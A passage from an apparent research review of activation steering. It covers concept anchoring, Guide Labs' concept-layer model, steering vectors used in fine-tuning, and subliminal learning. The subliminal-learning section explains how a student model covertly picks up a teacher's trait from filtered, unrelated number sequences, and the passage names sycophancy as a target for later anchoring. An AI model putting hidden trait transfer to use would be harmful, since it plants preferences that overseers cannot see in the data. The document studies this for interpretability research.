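If the region does grow during training, that is another way training could make steering more predictable. A wider region allows larger errors in both strength and direction, so steering could become more reliable even while the concept direction keeps moving.

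## Training models so that concepts are easier to steer

Comparing checkpoints can't show that stable directions cause reliable steering, because a later checkpoint differs from an earlier one in almost every other way too. A more direct test would change how stable a concept's representation is and check whether steering changes. Ordinary post-training changes steerability only as a side effect, but some newer training methods deliberately shape a concept's representation. They penalise the model for representing the concept in the wrong place, pass its outputs through named concepts, or push activations along a steering vector during training.

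### Anchoring a concept to a chosen direction

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, decide where a concept will go before training starts. They tested this on autoencoders, networks that squeeze an input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. The inputs were colours, and each network represented a colour as a vector z with four or five numbers, rescaled to length 1. To put red on the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0), they minimised

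loss = reconstruction error + λ₁ · separation + λ₂ · (1 − z · v)

The last term applies only to examples labelled red. It is 0 when z points along the anchor and 1 when z is perpendicular to it. The separation term is the average of (z_i · z_j)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples. This power is 0.37 for a pair with a cosine of 0.99 and almost 0 for a pair with a cosine of 0.9, so the term only pushes apart colours whose vectors nearly coincide.

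About 83 of the 96,064 training examples, less than 0.1 per cent, carried the label "red". The labels were deliberately unreliable, and pure red received that label only 8 per cent of the time. But the training set contained just 512 colours, each shown about 190 times, so 83 labels is not a small number for this task.

To suppress red in the trained network, Fraser and Wielopolski subtract the part of z that lies along the anchor:

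z′ = z − (z · v) v

In the full version of the method, this applies only where z · v is positive. They reason that the change in z is proportional to its cosine with the anchor, so the squared error in the rebuilt colour should grow with the square of that cosine. A colour with a cosine of 0.5 should have about a quarter of the squared error of pure red. They also tried removing red permanently by zeroing the weights that write to and read from the first axis.

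The table shows how much each intervention raised the reconstruction error. The second design adds penalties that push all colours off red's axis early in training, which leaves the axis free for red.

| Colour | Suppression, anchor only | Zeroed weights, anchor only | Suppression, axis reserved | Zeroed weights, axis reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
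| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Zeroing the weights in the simpler design destroyed cyan as well as red, because the network had represented cyan at the opposite end of the same axis. Assigning a concept to a chosen direction therefore does not ensure that the direction represents only that concept.

These networks were the most selective from 60 training runs of each design. Across runs, a colour's similarity to red accounted for most of the variation in how much it was damaged, with an R² of 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression and 0.86 ± 0.15 for zeroed weights. This comes closer than most steering studies to predicting the effect on a single input. However, the main results compare two anchored designs, so they can't show that anchoring made the effect more predictable. An ordinary autoencoder with four dimensions might respond just as regularly along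 whatever direction it had learned for red.

Anchoring did no visible harm here, since the selected networks rebuilt every colour in the table almost perfectly before any intervention. Training was awkward, though, because Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed values of λ that worked and had to adjust the penalties during training on a schedule they tuned by hand.

### From colours to language

The follow-up project, *SCA2*, moves to small transformers that complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". Its first experiments labelled about 0.12 per cent of the equations, each as a whole, without marking which word was red. The anchor penalty then pulled too many activations towards red's axis, including those for other colours and even the plus and equals signs. Pushing all activations away from the axis kept the other colours off it, and concentrating the penalty on the positions already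 closest to the anchor kept most of the effect on the red word. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the level without an anchor. These experiments tested where red was represented and did not yet test steering.

The project's next planned subjects are abstract operations such as addition, followed by small language models and fine-tuned larger ones. Sycophancy is the leading candidate for a safety-related concept.

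Anchoring a concept will be harder in a language model than in the colour task. The autoencoder's vector only has to represent a colour, so pure red can lie entirely on the anchor. A language model's activation for a sycophantic reply also has to represent the topic, the grammar and the likely next word. If that activation had a cosine of 1 with the sycophancy anchor, it couldn't represent any of these. The pull towards the anchor would have to be weak, or act on only part of the activation.

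If the pull is weak, the model may also form a second copy of the concept elsewhere. *SCA2* argues that searching a finished model can miss such copies, so suppressing the known ones may not remove the behaviour. Anchoring avoids this problem only if the model relies solely on the anchored copy, and testing the anchor's position can't show whether it does.

### A built-in concept layer

The company Guide Labs builds named concepts into the architecture. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which writes text by filling in masked positions. A concept layer sits between the transformer and the output layer. In simplified form, it makes the final activation a sum:

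h = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + u + r

Each e is the direction for one named concept, and each a is how active that concept is. The vector u holds concepts that the model found without labels, and r holds whatever is left over. If w is the output vector for a token, the token's logit is

w · h = a₁(w · e₁) + a₂(w · e₂) + … + w · u + w · r

Raising a₁ by Δ therefore changes the logit by exactly Δ(w · e₁), whatever the prompt. Suppose a₁ is the activity of a tenancy-law concept, and w · e₁ is 2 for the word "lease" and −1 for "install". Raising a₁ by 0.5 adds 1 to the logit of "lease" and subtracts 0.5 from the logit of "install". The propensity for "lease" over "install" rises by 1.5 on every input, so the direct effect can't raise it on some inputs and lower it on others.

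The same calculation works for a vector added just before the output layer of any transformer, so this property is not unique to Guide Labs' model. Guide Labs adds training that ties each direction to a named concept. According to its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an automatic annotator labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts.

The calculation also covers only an edit's direct effect on the logits. The change in a word's probability still depends on the other logits, and once an edit changes one word, that word affects how the model fills in the rest, so no formula gives the effect on a whole answer. A constant change in logits also can't make a model choose the honest option when that option is A in some questions and B in others. Setting a concept's activity to zero removes only the named copy of the concept, and u and r could still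 carry some of the same information.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports the company's own test of steering. The test used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, and another language model scored the answers.

| | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| With steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |

Steered text kept 84 per cent of the baseline quality. Nguyen concludes from the harmonic mean, 0.997, that adherence and quality both stay high, but this is the value obtained by combining the two averages in the table. Combining averages hides answers that contain the concept but make no sense, which *AxBench* avoids by scoring each answer separately. If half the answers scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even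 though every answer had failed.

Like the averages in *AxBench*, the concept score does not show how much results vary across prompts. Nguyen compares steering only with no steering. Testing difference-in-means steering and prompting on the same concepts and prompts would show how much the concept layer helps.

Guide Labs claims that its concept layer reduces capability only slightly, and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. The layer makes up 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the model scores within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because the models differ in compute, this comparison can't isolate the layer's effect. The company has better evidence from training models with and without the layer across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. It reports that the layer shifts the scaling trend by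 a small, fixed amount.

It also reports that concepts become cleaner with scale. Models from larger training runs predicted concepts more accurately, separated named concepts from unnamed ones better, passed more of each prediction through concepts, and matched the labels more closely. If this holds up, it supports the link between training and cleaner representations, but it doesn't show that steering becomes more even across prompts.

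### Adding a steering vector during training

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, steer a model with vectors during fine-tuning and test it without them. Before fine-tuning, they run the model on each training question with the reference answer and with the model's own answer. Each question's vector is the difference between the average activations for the two answers at a middle layer. During fine-tuning, they turn the activation at each answer token a tenth of the way towards that question's vector, compute the usual loss, and update the weights.

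The table gives average test accuracy over three random seeds. GSM8K and MATH are sets of maths problems, and MBPP tests programming. In the distillation row, the reference answers come from a larger model that reasons at length.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | With steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 42.5% | 47.1% |
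| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH, distillation | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 46.1% | 46.5% |

The vector's direction matters, since replacing the vector with random noise lowered the small model's GSM8K accuracy from 59.1 to 54.8 per cent in a single run. Giving each question its own vector mattered much less. When Chen and colleagues added vectors instead of rotating activations, one average vector for the whole dataset gave 62.9 per cent, the same as separate vectors.

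The method improved maths accuracy without making the models easier to steer. Adding the vector to a trained model at test time made it perform worse, even though the model had been trained with the vector present. Training also moved the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector (cosine about −0.05), while ordinary fine-tuning moved them partly along it. Chen and colleagues think the vector supplies the style and format of the reference answers, leaving the weights to learn what makes an answer correct. This explains the perpendicular change, but it is less clear why the model should do better without the vector at test time.

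Chen and colleagues also tried a direction for correctness in reinforcement learning. When all eight of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, each gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. They therefore score each wrong answer by how far its activations lie along the difference between the activations of earlier correct and wrong answers. They add a tenth of the standardised score to the answer's weight in training, so the model moves towards the wrong answers that look most like correct ones. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.8 to 84.5 per cent.

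They computed this direction once and kept it fixed while the model changed. The direction was useful, which suggests that it kept some of its meaning during training, though it may have helped only in the early steps. Neither experiment measured how much a model's response to steering varies across inputs.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also learn a steering vector from another model's text. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a preference from a teacher model's outputs, even though the outputs are unrelated to that preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this effect with a single direction.

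Their teacher is a chat model with an instruction such as "You love cats". It writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything related to the trait. The student starts as the same model without the instruction, and they fine-tune it on 10,000 of these examples. They define the teacher's vector as the average change in activations that the instruction causes. At step n of the student's training, they compute

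alignment = cos(teacher's vector, student's activations at step n − original activations)

The alignment rose steadily over the first 1,000 steps and became high for every trait tested. It stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a teacher given a neutral instruction, so the rise doesn't come from training on number sequences in general.

Blank and colleagues also tested whether the direction causes the preference. Steering the original model with the student's learned vector made it express the preference more often. Resetting the student's activations along that vector to their original values removed more than half of the preference. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

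A trait's steerability also predicted whether the student would learn it. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate at which steering produced a preference for the animal correlated with the student's preference after training (0.752). Preferences for the four animals with a steering rate of zero did not transfer.

When the researchers replaced the instruction with a steering vector, students learned to imitate even random vectors. Their activations shifted as the steered teacher's did, and they became better at predicting its text. But students showed a trait only if steering with the vector could already produce it. Training can therefore install a direction in a model without that direction having any useful effect on behaviour, which is evidence against the idea that a well-established direction is enough for steering.

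These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose models did not learn the vector. The difference is that Chen and colleagues added the vector to the student during training, whereas here only the teacher was steered. Suppose that fitting the training text requires the student's activations to move 3 units along some direction. The student's weights have to learn the whole shift if only the teacher was steered, but they have nothing left to learn along that direction if a vector added to the student already supplies it.

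The transfer also depended on the optimiser used to train the student. The gradient from each batch pointed only slightly along the teacher's vector, and much larger gradients in a few parameters obscured this signal. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradient, which let the small but consistent signal build up. Plain gradient descent reached a similar loss without transferring the preference. Blank and colleagues cite concurrent work that achieved the transfer with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but they could not reproduce that result.

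The experiments mostly used LoRA, which limits how the weights can change. When all the weights were updated, students learned the vector less consistently and did not pick up the preferences. Pretraining also updates all the weights, so it is uncertain how far the mechanism applies there. The main tests measured average trait rates, activations and prediction loss, so they provide little evidence about general ability or how evenly a student would respond to further steering.

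### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train language models from the same random weights, on the same data in the same order, and vary only the strength of the anchor penalty that holds a concept in place. The penalty would be zero, low or high, and each setting would need several random seeds.

However, an anchor both fixes the concept's position and pulls examples of the concept together, which makes them easier to separate from other text. If anchored models steered better, either effect could be the cause. To distinguish them, another group of models could have an anchor that pulls just as strongly but rotates slowly during training, stopping at the same place as the fixed one. A third group, with a fixed anchor but randomly assigned labels, would show whether the penalty changes steering regardless of the concept.

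The researchers would then extract a difference-in-means vector from every finished model and steer each model by the same fraction of its activation length. Using the anchor as the steering vector would unfairly favour the anchored models, because only they have a direction known in advance. The researchers would record the slope of propensity against steering strength for every test input.

The average slope alone would not be enough, as inputs A and B from the first section show.

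| Model | Slope on input A | Slope on input B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.15 |
| Anchored, stronger response | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.30 |
| Anchored, more even response | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Steering has twice the average effect on the model in the second row, but it still backfires on input B. The model in the last row is no easier to steer on average, but steering it never backfires. The main measures should therefore be the share of anti-steerable inputs and the spread of slopes relative to their mean, alongside the models' scores on ordinary tasks.

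Researchers could start with *SCA2*'s colour equations, which would take little compute. They could also make the same comparison with the matched models Guide Labs has already trained with and without a concept layer. If models with fixed anchors had fewer reversals than models with rotating ones, that would be good evidence that stability itself matters. If both groups did equally well and beat the ordinary models, the benefit would come from separating the concept more cleanly, not from how long its direction had stayed fixed.
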